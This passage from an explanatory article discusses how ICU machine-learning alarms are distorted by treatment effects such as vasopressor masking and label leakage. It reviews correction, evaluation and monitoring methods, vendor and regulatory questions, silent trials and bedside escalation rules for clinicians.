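These studies used different models, patients and questions, so they don't compare the two tasks directly, but the tasks differ in ways that probably matter. A doctor at the bedside has one patient, little time and a score that may already have influenced her. She can't check the score against the patient's outcome because she doesn't know it yet. A reviewer compares a whole group of patients with her expectations, and the software then compares those expectations with the group's outcomes. The software also combines the judgements of many reviewers and lists the largest disagreements first.

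Rule review therefore works much better when a learned pattern contradicts medical knowledge than when the pattern agrees with it, as these invented examples illustrate.

| Problem | Explanation for one patient | Rule for reviewers | Would reviewers object? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment masking | Norepinephrine: −6 | Patients on norepinephrine have a below-average risk of death | Probably, because they expect a higher risk |
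| Label leakage | New antibiotic order: +11 | Patients with a new antibiotic order have an above-average risk of sepsis | Probably not, because they expect this |
| Masking with no drug input | Mean pressure of 72: −4 | Patients with a mean pressure above 70 have a below-average risk | Probably not, because the rule seems sensible |

Leakage is the hardest problem for expert reviewers to find because the leaked information is clinicians' own judgement. Doctors order antibiotics for patients they think are septic, and reviewers with the same training will agree that those patients are at high risk. The experts' ranking then matches the data, so the disagreement score is close to zero.

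Clinicians can miss a fault in the label for a similar reason. Digitale and colleagues found no major problem when they reviewed the disputed rules. But their label grouped children whom nobody had tried to extubate with those whose extubation failed. They acknowledge that the model therefore mainly predicts when clinicians choose to extubate, not whether an attempt would succeed. Reviewing individual rules could not reveal this, because the team checked every rule against the same faulty outcome.

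Developers could help reviewers notice the dependence by including treatment in each subgroup's description, even if the rule doesn't mention it. "Mean pressure above 70" looks harmless, but a reviewer who also sees that 60% of the subgroup is on norepinephrine has a reason to ask what the pressure would be without the drug.

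## Correcting the model

Staff are unlikely to notice that an alarm depends on treatment, so developers have to correct the model. The right correction depends on the fault. If a sepsis alarm fires because a doctor has just ordered a culture, changing the inputs or their timing may be enough. If the alarm does not fire for patients on norepinephrine because few treated patients in the training data had a recorded event, the fault is in the recorded outcomes, and removing the drug from the inputs will not fix it.

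### Removing treatment inputs

The simplest remedy is to delete drug orders and doses from the inputs and retrain. In *Treatment Recommendations for Clinical Deterioration on the Wards*, Pulick, Carey and colleagues (2026) studied which treatments deteriorating patients needed outside the ICU. They left treatments out of the inputs to prevent label leakage and keep current treatment habits from influencing the predictions.

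Other inputs can still reveal those habits. One of the team's models received test results with the missing values left blank, and another could receive a flag showing whether a value was measured or filled in. The blanks and the flag both show which tests staff chose to order. Vital signs also still reflect the drug's effect.

Developers can measure how much information remains by training a second model to predict, from the remaining inputs, whether each patient is on a vasopressor. If the predictions are accurate, the alarm can still separate treated from untreated patients. Inaccurate predictions point to a different problem, which is that the alarm cannot distinguish a natural pressure of 70 from one that a drug maintains.

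Removal therefore suits new orders better than continuing infusions.

### Changing the timing

Developers can hide each new order from the model for a set period, such as 12 hours, instead of deleting it, and then include it as part of the patient's continuing care. The accident patient's antibiotic order at 09:20 would reach the model at 21:20, too late to trigger an alarm about an infection that clinicians already suspected. The related culture order needs the same delay because it also reveals their suspicion.

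Labels are harder to re-time. For the hypothetical man with pneumonia, time zero was 14:15, when the norepinephrine pump started. If developers remove vasopressors from the definition, he has no event, because his blood pressure never fell to 65. It is better to keep the label but drop every time step after the doctor's order at 14:05, in both training and testing. The model then has to learn from his lactate of 2.8 and his falling blood pressure.

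Records of patients without an event need a similar cutoff, for example at the same hour of stay as for a patient who had an event, so that they do not extend to discharge.

This correction removes the easiest predictions, so the AUROC will probably fall even if the alarm becomes more useful. It also means the model is not trained on treated patients. A hospital that wants an alarm for patients already on norepinephrine needs a second model that predicts a different event, such as cardiac arrest. Patients whose infections nobody suspected still have no sepsis label, regardless of timing.

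### Labels from chart review

Clinicians can supply the missing labels by reading charts. In the ward study, reviewers at four US health systems examined 3,995 hospital stays in which an existing early warning score, eCART, had flagged the patient. They judged that the patient had really deteriorated in 2,480 of the stays and that the flags in the other 1,515 were false alarms. For each deterioration, they recorded the treatments that would have been lifesaving, including any that the patient died before receiving, which a label based on drug orders would have missed.

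The models predicted the need for most of the ten treatments with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.9. These figures come from wards, so an ICU would have to repeat the review on its own patients.

The method's main drawback is the clinician time it requires. The reviewers could read notes written after the flag, which helped them identify the cause but also revealed how the case turned out. They did not decide when each treatment should have started, so their labels cannot be used to judge whether an alarm came early enough.

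The reviewers examined only patients eCART had flagged, so they never saw anyone it had missed. An ICU that reviews only patients who triggered its alarm will likewise leave the masked patients unlabeled. It should also review a sample of patients with low scores, especially those on vasopressors, and account for the extra sampling when it calculates how common events are.

### Entering dose and trend

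In the invented cohort of 1,000 patients, a yes/no entry for vasopressors did not show which patients' doses were rising. Developers can replace the entry with the current dose, its change over the last hour and the last four hours, and the highest dose of the day. Pulick and colleagues similarly summarised measurements as minimums, maximums, averages and rates of change over 24 hours.

The model's inputs have to cover every vasopressor. If staff add vasopressin while holding norepinephrine steady, the norepinephrine trend will be flat even though the patient needs more support. The inputs should also include the blood pressure target, because a patient whose nurse is aiming for 80 mmHg to protect the brain will need more drug than an equally ill patient with a target of 65 mmHg.

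This remedy requires accurate infusion records, preferably straight from the pumps, because a dose charted 25 minutes late will give the wrong trend. It also assumes that someone adjusts the dose as the patient's condition changes. If the nurse is busy elsewhere and the dose stays the same while blood pressure falls, only the pressure trend shows the warning, so the model needs both trends.

Dose inputs also make the model more dependent on local practice. The respiratory alarm from Bern performed poorly in Amsterdam when its inputs included drugs, and more detailed drug inputs could make such a failure worse.

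### Learning severity from comparisons

A more ambitious approach replaces the outcome the model learns from with clinicians' comparisons of patient states. Dyagilev and Saria (2015) argue in *Learning (Predictive) Risk Scores in the Presence of Censoring due to Interventions* that clinicians find it hard to put a number on severity but can often say which of two states is worse. These comparisons do not depend on whether treatment later prevented an event.

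Their software learns a score g from pairs in which state A is more severe than state B. For each pair, the penalty is approximately

max(0, 1 − [g(A) − g(B)])

The penalty is zero if A scores at least one point higher than B, and it grows as the gap shrinks or reverses. A second penalty applies when a patient's score changes quickly between consecutive measurements, because sepsis usually develops over hours.

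They tested the method on 16,234 adult ICU patients from MIMIC-II, an earlier version of the Boston database. Software generated 12,000 training pairs from a guideline that sorts patients into four stages, from no sign of sepsis to septic shock. A linear version of the score ordered 86.0% of new pairs correctly, and a version built from decision trees ordered 94.6% correctly. APACHE II, a standard severity score, ordered 68% correctly, and SOFA 63%.

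The scores also predicted septic shock within 48 hours, with AUROCs of 0.836 to 0.878 depending on the version and settings. A model trained directly on septic shock reached 0.864, so learning from comparisons reduced accuracy only slightly, if at all, on these patients.

The main evidence that the method resists changes in treatment comes from a simulation. Dyagilev and Saria invented a disease that raises either temperature or white cell count until the patient dies or receives treatment. They trained a logistic regression on patients' deaths and trained their own scores on comparisons, then changed who received treatment.

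| Treatment of severe patients | Logistic regression | Linear score | Tree score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None in training or testing | 0.974 | 0.973 | 0.974 |
| High temperature 10% of the time in training, none in testing | 0.963 | 0.974 | 0.981 |
| High temperature 30% of the time in training, none in testing | 0.769 | 0.973 | 0.981 |
| High temperature 30% of the time in training, high white cell count 30% in testing | 0.510 | 0.978 | 0.996 |

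In the last row, logistic regression ranked patients almost at random. It had learned to associate a high temperature with fairly low risk because treatment had saved the patients who had one.

The simulation favors the new method in one respect. The simulated treatment returns the patient to a mild state, so a normal temperature means that the patient is better. The simulation includes no treatment like norepinephrine, which can restore a normal blood pressure while the patient remains in shock.

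The ICU comparisons have this weakness too. Their rule for septic shock requires a systolic pressure below 90 mmHg for at least 30 minutes, so a patient whose vasopressor keeps it at 95 falls into a less severe stage. Their rule for severe sepsis requires an infection code or the word "sepsis" or "septic" in the record, so it again depends on someone having recognised the illness. The inputs include ventilation and the inspired oxygen fraction but not fluids.

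Doctors could avoid the first problem by ordering the pairs themselves and taking the vasopressor dose into account, although the score can reflect dose only if dose is an input. This would again take time, and Dyagilev and Saria consider it unrealistic to collect thousands of pairs from experts. But in related work, they found that about 150 pairs were enough for a score to match APACHE and SOFA at ranking severity.

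A severity score also measures something different from a risk estimate. After 81 single doses of intravenous fluid, the scores' upward trend weakened or reversed in 75% to 84% of cases. A measure of a patient's current condition should change in this way, but the change does not show what would have happened without the fluid.

### Weighting untreated patients

To estimate risk without treatment, developers can use the patients whom staff did not treat and correct for how unusual they are. *Inverse probability weighting* gives each untreated patient the weight

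w = 1 / P(untreated | X)

where X is everything on record that influenced the decision to treat. If only one in ten patients like her went untreated, she counts as ten people.

Suppose an ICU has 100 severe and 900 mild patients, and staff treat most of the severe ones.

| Group | All patients | Untreated | Untreated who deteriorate | Weight | Weighted patients | Weighted events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
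| Severe | 100 | 10 | 6 | 10 | 100 | 60 |
| Mild | 900 | 800 | 40 | 1.125 | 900 | 45 |
| Total | 1,000 | 810 | 46 | | 1,000 | 105 |

The raw risk among untreated patients is 46/810, or 5.7%, which is low because nearly all of them are mild cases. The weighted risk of 105/1,000, or 10.5%, estimates the risk if staff treated nobody.

If severity is a model input, the model can learn the separate risks of 60% and 5% from the untreated patients without weighting them. Weighting matters when the decision to treat depended on something the alarm does not use. For example, researchers may know a patient's severity from a later chart review, which is not available to a live alarm.

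The estimate for severe patients is based on only ten people. Six of them had events, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 31% to 83%, and one more event would raise the overall estimate from 10.5% to 11.5%. The weights can also be wrong. If a model estimates the severe patients' chance of going untreated at 5% instead of 10%, their weight doubles to 20 and the estimated overall risk rises to 15%.

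The method needs the same three assumptions as any estimate of untreated risk: exchangeability, consistency and positivity. If staff treated every severe patient, for example, positivity would fail and the weight would be one divided by zero.

Repeated decisions make the weights more extreme. Clinicians can start norepinephrine at any hour, so to estimate a patient's risk over eight untreated hours, developers multiply the probabilities of remaining untreated in each hour and use the inverse of the product as the weight. The weight is about 6 if that probability is 80% an hour, but 256 if it is 50%, and one patient can then dominate the result.

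Weighting did not correct the estimates when Lyu and colleagues tried it on their ICU records. In the weighted analysis of patients with high potassium, insulin appeared to make a fall below 5.5 mmol/L less likely by 23 percentage points, although insulin lowers potassium. The confidence interval was wide, from a reduction of 47 points to an increase of 2. Their database was large, but this analysis could use only 113 stays in which both treatment choices were plausible.

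### Looking for hidden confounders in notes

Weighting can correct only for confounders recorded in the database. In *Confounder Detection via Treatment Intent*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2026) looked for those that were missing. They first estimated how mechanical ventilation affected deaths among ventilated patients in three ICU databases, from Boston, Amsterdam and Salzburg, adjusting for age, sex, SOFA score and physiological measurements. In all three, ventilation appeared to increase deaths. They regard this as a near-certain sign of hidden confounding, because doctors usually ventilate these patients for good reason.

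One proposed way to find confounders is to show a doctor two patients who look alike in the database, one ventilated and one not, and ask why their treatment differed. Anything that confounded the decision must have been available to the doctor who made it. If the patients' recorded measurements match, something other than those measurements probably explains the difference.

The team tested a version of this with clinical notes in place of doctors:

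1. They trained a model on MIMIC-III to predict ventilation from the measurements and the notes together.
2. They selected 2,000 pairs of patients with a similar predicted chance of ventilation based on measurements alone.
3. In each pair, software listed the medical concepts that appeared only in the ventilated patient's notes.
4. It deleted each concept from the notes in turn. If the predicted chance of ventilation fell by more than one percentage point, the concept became a candidate confounder.

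Of the 20 most frequent candidates, the team judged 17 clinically plausible, including pneumonia, breathlessness and fluid around the lungs. The other three were pain, nausea and swelling.

The estimated harm stayed well above zero after the team adjusted for the plausible confounders. It fell slightly when they added the lung and infection concepts, then rose again when they added bleeding, injury and heart disease, but none of these changes was statistically significant.

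Plečko and colleagues suspect that the notes are too incomplete. Doctors documented even fluid around the lungs in only a minority of patients, so a condition missing from the notes may still have been present. There may also be confounders that nobody wrote down, such as how exhausted a patient looked. Some candidate confounders, such as a collapsed lung, can be complications of ventilation, in which case adjusting for them could introduce a new error.

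The method may be most useful to a hospital for deciding what to record in future. If doctors repeatedly name the effort of breathing as their reason for ventilating patients, nurses could chart that effort on a scale. A list of plausible confounders does not make an existing risk estimate safe to use.

### Testing a model with the opposite treatment

Lyu and colleagues tested their model of how a patient's record might continue by comparing simulations after an added drug order with simulations in which staff gave none of the drugs under test. Adding norepinephrine lowered the predicted chance of an adequate blood pressure.

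Testing the opposite treatment is stricter, because a model that has learned how treatments work should predict harm from the wrong one. The model failed this test in all four situations where the team tried it. When glucose was low, adding insulin improved the forecast about as much as adding dextrose, although insulin lowers glucose further. When a ventilated patient's oxygen saturation was low, turning the oxygen down seemed to help as much as turning it up.

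Part of the glucose result may come from differences in how often the model forecast a glucose test, because the team could count only simulations with one. The model forecast a test within the hour in 48% of simulations after dextrose and 41% after insulin, compared with 35% when neither was given. Differences in testing cannot explain the oxygen result, because nearly every simulation included a saturation reading.

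The same model predicted side effects much better. In patients with high potassium, insulin raised the predicted probability of a dangerously low glucose by 3.1 percentage points, compared with at most 0.6 for the other drugs tested. Doctors rarely order a drug for its side effects, so these are less confounded by the reasons for prescribing it. A developer who tests only side effects could therefore wrongly conclude that a model has learned the effects of treatment, when its predictions still mix a drug's main effect with the effects of the illness.

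A model can also be checked against completed trials. In the RECOVERY trial, the steroid dexamethasone cut the death rate of ventilated Covid-19 patients by 36%. The model's simulation of that trial showed a reduction of only 5%, with a confidence interval that included no effect. The model did match a second trial, in which a muscle relaxant made no difference to deaths. This is weak support, because no single order changed the model's predicted risk of death by more than 2.5 points, so it would probably have matched any trial that found no effect. The simulations also differed from both trials in their endpoints and control groups.

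### Evaluating a model when treatment changes outcomes

Treatment also distorts the data used to test corrected models. If evaluators include treated patients, good predictions look wrong when treatment prevents the predicted event. Excluding those patients leaves an unusually healthy group.

Weighting can help only if similar patients received different treatments. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, point out that hospitals often follow fixed rules, such as giving extra support to everyone above a certain score. That leaves no untreated patients above the cut-off to weight.

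A randomised trial solves this problem because its control group shows what happens without the intervention. The usual analysis ignores the treated group, which wastes data. Chen and colleagues use some of that data in two ways. First, they use the control group to estimate each treated patient's risk without the intervention, and count that patient partly as an event and partly as a non-event. Second, they start from the treated patients' real outcomes and subtract the intervention's estimated effect. The final AUROC combines the average of these two results with the AUROC from the control group.

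They tested the method on data from a Michigan trial that randomly assigned 1,518 discharged patients to receive follow-up phone calls or not. They wanted to know whether Epic's model predicted readmission better than an older score. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the usual analysis needed more than 1,000 patients, while the new method needed about 200.

This is a large saving, but the result depends on how well the team could estimate risks and effects from the same small dataset. Phone calls after discharge are also much simpler than ICU care, where no hospital could randomly withhold norepinephrine from patients in shock to create a control group.

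### When an alarm changes its own data

Even a corrected model creates new confounding once staff prevent deterioration by responding to its alarms. Suppose 60 patients in an ICU would deteriorate without an alarm. The alarm flags 100 patients, including 40 of the 60, and staff prevent deterioration in 30 of those 40.

| | Without a response to the alarm | With a response |
|---|---|---|
| Events in the 100 flagged patients | 40 | 10 |
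| Events in unflagged patients | 20 | 20 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 67% | 33% |
| Apparent positive predictive value | 40% | 10% |

The model has not changed, but its measured performance has fallen by at least half because its alarms helped patients. If the hospital retrains on the new records, the model will learn that patients like these 100 have a risk of only 10%, and the next version may stop flagging them. This is the same as the asthma problem, except that here the alarm caused the extra care.

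In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) propose detecting real faults under these conditions by monitoring only patients who received no extra treatment and comparing outcomes at the same predicted risk. An overall AUROC or error rate would mislead, because the untreated group contains mostly low-risk patients and its make-up changes as staff learn to trust the alarm.

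If 20 of 100 untreated patients with a score near 20% deteriorated last year and 30 of 100 did this year, the score now understates the risk for these patients, regardless of how many others staff treated. A *CUSUM* (cumulative sum) chart can detect such a change early. It adds up the differences between predicted and actual outcomes, patient by patient, and gives a warning when the total passes a limit. Feng and colleagues' version adjusts the limit as the patients and the model change.

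The method works under either of two assumptions. The first is that, among patients with the same score and the same other recorded factors, the decision to treat was unrelated to how they would have fared without treatment. This is unlikely in an ICU, where doctors act on a lot of information that isn't in the record. The second is that any bias from unrecorded reasons for treatment stays constant. If the risk among untreated patients is always ten points lower than among everyone with the same score, a rise from 20% to 30% still reflects a real change.

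The second assumption can fail as doctors come to trust the alarm. At first, they may overrule it for patients who look well. Later they may follow it more automatically, so the few untreated patients are no longer especially healthy. The event rate among untreated patients then rises even though the model is as accurate as before, and the chart gives a false warning.

Too much trust in a model can also delay a genuine warning that its scores are wrong. If staff treat almost everyone with a high score, few untreated patients remain for checking those scores. Feng and colleagues avoid weighting partly because a small probability of going untreated makes it unstable, but their method still needs enough untreated patients to detect a change.

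Researchers applied a monitoring chart to a model that predicts nausea after surgery, a much simpler setting than intensive care. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the chart flagged a version of the model that was not being updated, while a version that the team kept retraining remained accurate. Hospitals that retrain a model need to keep separate data for monitoring, since using the same outcomes for both can bias the monitoring.

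### When only a randomised trial will do

Old records are enough to show that an alarm uses an antibiotic order, and a silent trial can show whether the alarm comes before staff act. Neither can show how many events the alarm would prevent. Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020) explain why in *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction*.

When a model makes one prediction per patient, responding to its predictions can prevent at most the number of events it catches. If the model catches 100 events and the response works half the time, the response prevents 50. But two models that each catch 100 events can differ greatly in how many of those patients treatment can help.

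Repeated alerts make the calculation harder. Suppose a model run on an old record triggers alarms at 02:00, 03:00 and 04:00 before a cardiac arrest at 05:00. An hourly evaluation counts three successes. In real use, a nurse might have responded at 02:00, which would have changed the patient's readings, the later alarms and perhaps the arrest. The old record does not show what would have happened after that response. Counting only the first alarm gives an upper limit on the number of preventable events.

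A hospital therefore needs a randomised trial to find out whether an alarm reduces deaths or cardiac arrests, whether relying on it delays care when it does not go off, or which of two models to use when they flag different patients. Schuler and colleagues suggest running the model for everyone but suppressing its alerts in the control group, or randomly choosing which model triggers the alerts. Such a trial is far easier to justify than one that withholds a drug, because staff can still treat every patient as they see fit.

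If the same nurses care for both groups, habits they learn from the alarm may change how they treat the controls, so randomising whole units may work better than randomising patients. The trial also has to be large enough to analyse patients on vasopressors separately. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in their risk of death from 20% to 17%, it would need about 2,600 such patients in each group, and more if it randomises units.

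## What clinicians should do before, during and after use

Most hospitals will not run a randomised trial before they switch on an alarm, but they can question the vendor, test the alarm on their own patients, agree on what staff should do when its output conflicts with the patient's condition, and review the events it misses. Hospitals have tried some of these steps, but the procedure as a whole is untested.

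| Step | Who does it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Question the vendor | AI committee, with an ICU doctor, nurse and pharmacist | Judgment, aimed at faults that researchers found in other models |
| Run a silent trial | AI committee and a data analyst | Mass General Brigham and Tufts Medicine both ran a sepsis model this way |
| Check the patient independently | Nurses and doctors | The checks are ordinary intensive care; using them to catch a model's errors is judgment |
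| Review missed events | ICU doctor, nurse and pharmacist | Judgment |
| Suspend the alarm | Shift leader, then AI committee | Judgment; researchers have tried a monitoring chart on a model for nausea after surgery |

The first two steps agree with advice from Pinsky and colleagues and from Matos and colleagues. Both groups include intensive care specialists, but the advice is their own opinion, not a professional society's guideline.

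### Questions for the vendor

Matos and colleagues argue that clinicians should help choose the ICU products they use, which does not always happen. They compare a prediction model to pulse pressure variation, a measure of how much the pulse changes with each breath, which helps doctors predict whether a patient will respond to fluid. The first studies of this measure required a regular heart rhythm and ventilator breaths of 8 to 12 mL per kilogram. Doctors learn to check such conditions before they rely on the measure. An alarm based on machine learning also has conditions for reliable use, and a patient on norepinephrine may not meet them.

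| Question | What a good answer contains |
|---|---|
| What exactly does the alarm predict? | The label as a written rule, with time zero, exclusions and every staff action that counts towards it |
| Which drugs, orders and test counts does it use? | A complete list, with the time at which each item reaches the live model |
| How well does it do before staff act? | Sensitivity and positive predictive value before the first relevant order, at the threshold the hospital will use |
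| How well does it do in patients already on vasopressors? | Events caught and missed in ICU patients, with steady and rising doses shown separately |
| What happens to the score when only a drug entry changes? | Results from several hundred records, including an irrelevant drug for comparison |
| How long does the alarm stay quiet after it fires? | The muting rule, and whether a rising dose ends the mute |
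| What will the hospital receive after purchase? | Every stored score, the inputs behind it, and notice before any change to the model |

An AUROC of 0.91 across 40 hospitals doesn't answer any of these questions. A useful answer, with invented numbers, would be: "We had 412 events in ICU patients. The alarm fired before the first order in 118 of them. It detected 120 of the 172 events in patients who were not on a vasopressor and 96 of the 240 in patients who were." From this, the committee can calculate that sensitivity is 70% in untreated patients and 40% in treated ones, and that the alarm came before staff acted in 29% of events. A hospital can use these figures to plan, even though they make the product look worse.

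Pinsky and colleagues describe vendors' ready-made systems as convenient but inconsistent in transparency and performance. They recommend data cards, structured summaries of the data behind a model. For an ICU alarm, the committee should ask for a card that shows which kinds of unit the patients came from and how many received each vasopressor. If the vendor hasn't done some of these analyses, the hospital can do them during a silent trial, as long as the vendor hands over the scores.

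### What vendors have to disclose

US law exempts some decision-support software from medical-device regulation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains the limits of this exemption in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 6 January and reissued on 29 January. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, by FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026), gives an example that puts most ICU alarms outside the exemption. Software is a device if it analyses a patient's information to detect a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and then alerts a professional. Software that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements to guide immediate escalation of care is also a device.

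One reason is time pressure. To qualify for the exemption, software must let professionals review the basis for its recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software. Faruq and Deoras note that people rely more on automated suggestions when they have to act quickly. Their definition of this automation bias includes failing to act because no prompt appeared, which is the main danger of an alarm that does not sound for treated patients.

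A hospital should ask the vendor whether the FDA has authorised the alarm, and for what use. If the vendor claims the exemption, the committee should ask how the product meets each of its four criteria.

For clinical decision support software that does not count as a medical device, the FDA recommends a plain-language description of the intended use, required inputs, development data and clinical validation results, even if the software is proprietary. The recommendation does not apply to alarms that count as devices, but a hospital can reasonably demand the same information from their makers as a minimum. General validation results may not include performance before treatment.

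US hospitals have a second source of information. Since January 2025, certified health-record software that offers a predictive tool has had to give users 31 "source attributes". According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these include the tool's developer and funder, intended patients, known risks, training data, validation and monitoring plans. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) has withdrawn this requirement, which ends on 28 December 2026. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a final rule published on 28 October, presents its changes as reducing the burden on developers and increasing competition.

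The new rule also ends the requirement that developers manage the risks of their predictive tools, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026). Duties under customer contracts, FDA rules and nondiscrimination law can still apply. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) predicts that many of the dropped capabilities will now depend on contracts and market expectations, and advises providers to review their agreements. Some commenters on the proposal feared that vendors would bring such features back as paid extras.

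A hospital that already uses a certified product should save a copy of the product's source attributes before 28 December. After that date, each new contract or renewal should require the vendor to answer the vendor questions at no extra charge and to update its answers whenever the model changes.

The EU's AI Act sets duties for providers and users according to a system's level of risk. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a National Law Review article from July 2026, reports that an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type. Until those duties apply, a European hospital should also put its questions into the purchase contract.

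### A local silent trial

An alarm that did well on old records can do worse on a live feed because, as Pinsky and colleagues explain, archived data often differ from live data in quality and availability. A silent trial tests the alarm on the hospital's own live feed, including its late charting and missing infusion records.

1. The committee fixes the model version, threshold and muting rule, and writes down the event, time zero and the actions that show staff suspected it.
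2. The analyst connects the model to the live feed and stores every score together with the inputs the model received at that moment.
3. Nobody involved in care sees the scores. The analyst looks at them only after a delay, for example once patients have left the unit. Anyone who watched them live would have to decide whether to warn the staff, and each warning would change the result.
4. The pharmacist compares a sample of drug inputs with the pumps and the administration record. If the pump has run at 0.15 µg/kg/min since 14:00 but the model received no drug until 14:40, the hospital should fix the feed before it judges the model.
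5. At the end, the analyst runs the audits of pre-treatment performance, drug exposure and repeated predictions.

The trial has to last until enough events have occurred in patients on vasopressors. To estimate a sensitivity p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, the hospital needs roughly

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

events. If sensitivity is around 50% and the committee wants a margin of 10 percentage points, n is 96. A unit with 40 such events a year would need almost two and a half years. It could stop after one year and accept a margin of about 15 points, or pool its data with other units that prescribe in a similar way. Stopping after eight weeks with six events would tell it almost nothing about treated patients, however many patients the trial included.

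If the results are good, staff in one unit can start to see the alarm while an analyst checks how they respond. Pinsky and colleagues compare this early clinical stage to the first two phases of a drug trial, which establish safety before a larger trial tests the benefit. They point to DECIDE-AI, a reporting checklist for early studies of such systems, which the committee could use to plan what to record.

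### When to refuse an alarm

Some answers should end the purchase whatever the test results:

- The vendor will not disclose the label, the treatment inputs or the muting rule.
- The hospital cannot obtain the stored scores, and so could never count missed events.
- The vendor can change the model without notice.
- The hospital cannot switch the alarm off quickly, or the product replaces existing monitor alarms.

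The committee should also set minimum performance standards before it sees the results. It might reject an alarm that catches fewer than one in five events before the first order, or one whose sensitivity in treated patients is less than half that in untreated patients. These numbers are only examples. A unit with few experienced staff at night might accept a weaker alarm than a unit where a senior doctor is always present, because even a modest early warning would help it more.

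If the alarm works well until a patient starts a vasopressor, the hospital can approve it only for patients who are not on one, instead of rejecting it entirely. For patients on a vasopressor, the screen should then show "not assessed: on vasopressor" rather than a low number. Doctors already disregard pulse pressure variation in a similar way when a patient's heart rhythm is irregular.

### Keep the other alarms independent

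The learned alarm should not change threshold alarm limits, the nurses' observation schedule or the criteria for calling a doctor. If a low score lets the software widen a blood pressure limit or cancel a lactate test, a falsely low score both keeps the learned alarm silent and weakens or removes a check that could have caught the error.

Norepinephrine can also keep a threshold alarm silent, so the unit needs a rule based on the dose. One possible rule is that the nurse calls a doctor if any of the following occurs, whatever the model's score:

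- The total vasopressor dose rises within four hours by at least half and by at least 0.05 µg/kg/min, or staff add a second vasopressor.
- Lactate rises by 1 mmol/L or more.
- Urine output stays below 0.5 mL/kg/h for two hours.
- The patient becomes newly confused or drowsy.

Any two of these would bring a senior doctor to the bedside. The minimum rise of 0.05 prevents a call when a nurse changes a tiny dose from 0.02 to 0.03. The exact numbers are a starting point for the unit's consultants, who should first use past records to check how many calls a day the rule would have produced.

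Treatment can distort these checks too, so staff should use several of them together.

| Check | Worrying change | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Vasopressor dose now, one hour ago and four hours ago | Rising dose at the same pressure | A higher pressure target, a leaking line, a wrongly entered drug concentration |
| Lactate | Rising, or failing to fall | Epinephrine raises it; a failing liver clears it slowly |
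| Urine output | Falling | Diuretics raise it; some patients on dialysis pass little urine anyway |
| Mental state | New confusion or drowsiness | Sedatives; staff then have to rely on the pupils or a safe pause in sedation |
| Oxygen | More inspired oxygen for the same saturation | A pulse oximeter that reads too high |

Matos and colleagues cite an analysis of 7,126 patients with Covid-19 in which pulse oximeters overestimated oxygen saturation more in Asian, Black and Hispanic patients than in White patients. When an oximeter reading does not fit the patient's condition, an arterial blood sample gives a more reliable value.

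### The alarm fires after treatment has begun

If a sepsis alarm sounds ten minutes after a doctor orders a culture and an antibiotic, the doctor should not treat the alarm as independent evidence of sepsis or choose a stronger antibiotic because of it.

The alarm may still be useful. The nurse can check whether the patient has received the antibiotic, since more than an hour can pass between the order and the first dose. The doctor can check what has changed since she placed the order. If the only new item is her order, the alarm has probably added no information. If the blood pressure has fallen or lactate has come back at 4.1 mmol/L, the patient needs another review, whatever triggered the alarm.

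Staff should not stop looking for other causes just because the alarm agrees with the working diagnosis. A patient being treated for pneumonia can also be bleeding. The doctor should call a senior colleague if the vasopressor dose keeps rising or lactate has not begun to fall a few hours after treatment started.

### The alarm is silent in a patient on infusions

When a model gives no alert for a patient on vasopressors, staff should not assume that the patient is stable. The nurse should compare the total vasopressor dose with the dose one and four hours earlier, then check lactate, urine output, mental state and skin. Cold or mottled skin is a warning sign even when blood pressure is normal, but many models cannot use it because staff don't record it as a number.

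A low score is not a reason to space out observations, cancel a planned blood test, give the nurse an additional patient or postpone a doctor's review, and nobody should use the score to decide who can leave the ICU. A score can be wrong in new ways when a hospital uses it for a purpose its developers did not intend. Matos and colleagues describe research on SOFA, which some crisis plans used to ration intensive care. SOFA often overestimated the risk of death for Black patients and underestimated it for White patients.

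The nurse escalates when a criterion in the dose rule is met. Worry alone is also enough reason to call, because the nurse may have noticed something that is in neither the rule nor the record.

### The score falls just after a drug starts

When the score falls after a drug starts, staff cannot tell from the score alone whether the patient is recovering.

The nurse should note the last score before the drug started and the time of the first dose. Until a doctor has reviewed the patient, the team should plan care as if the earlier score still applied. The doctor should look for improvement in signs that the drug does not directly control. A vasopressor is expected to raise blood pressure, so falling lactate, more urine and warmer skin are better evidence of recovery.

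Doctors reduce vasopressors when blood pressure stays above its target and the patient's circulation looks adequate. A low score is not a reason to start or speed up this reduction, since the score may be low only because the drug is running. The same applies to antibiotics, oxygen and ventilator support. If the score falls while the dose or lactate rises, the nurse should call a doctor, as the dose rule requires.

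### Four hours with one patient

A hypothetical patient is on norepinephrine for suspected septic shock, and his nurse adjusts the infusion to keep his mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg. The alarm threshold is 0.25.

| | 02:00 | 04:00 | 06:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean arterial pressure (mmHg) | 68 | 68 | 68 |
| Norepinephrine (µg/kg/min) | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Lactate (mmol/L) | 2.1 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
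| Urine output (mL/kg/h) | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Model score | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.12 |

The alarm sounds at 02:00 and a doctor reviews him. By 06:00 he needs 2.75 times as much norepinephrine for the same pressure, his lactate has risen by 1.7 mmol/L and his urine output has halved. But the score has fallen by 61%, so he seems to be recovering on a screen that shows only the pressure and the score.

The dose rule would have prompted a call at 04:00, when the dose had risen by 75% and by 0.06 µg/kg/min. Lactate had risen by only 0.8 and urine output was not yet below the limit, so the patient met no other criterion. If the nurse waits until 06:00, the patient also meets the lactate criterion, and a senior doctor should come to the bedside.

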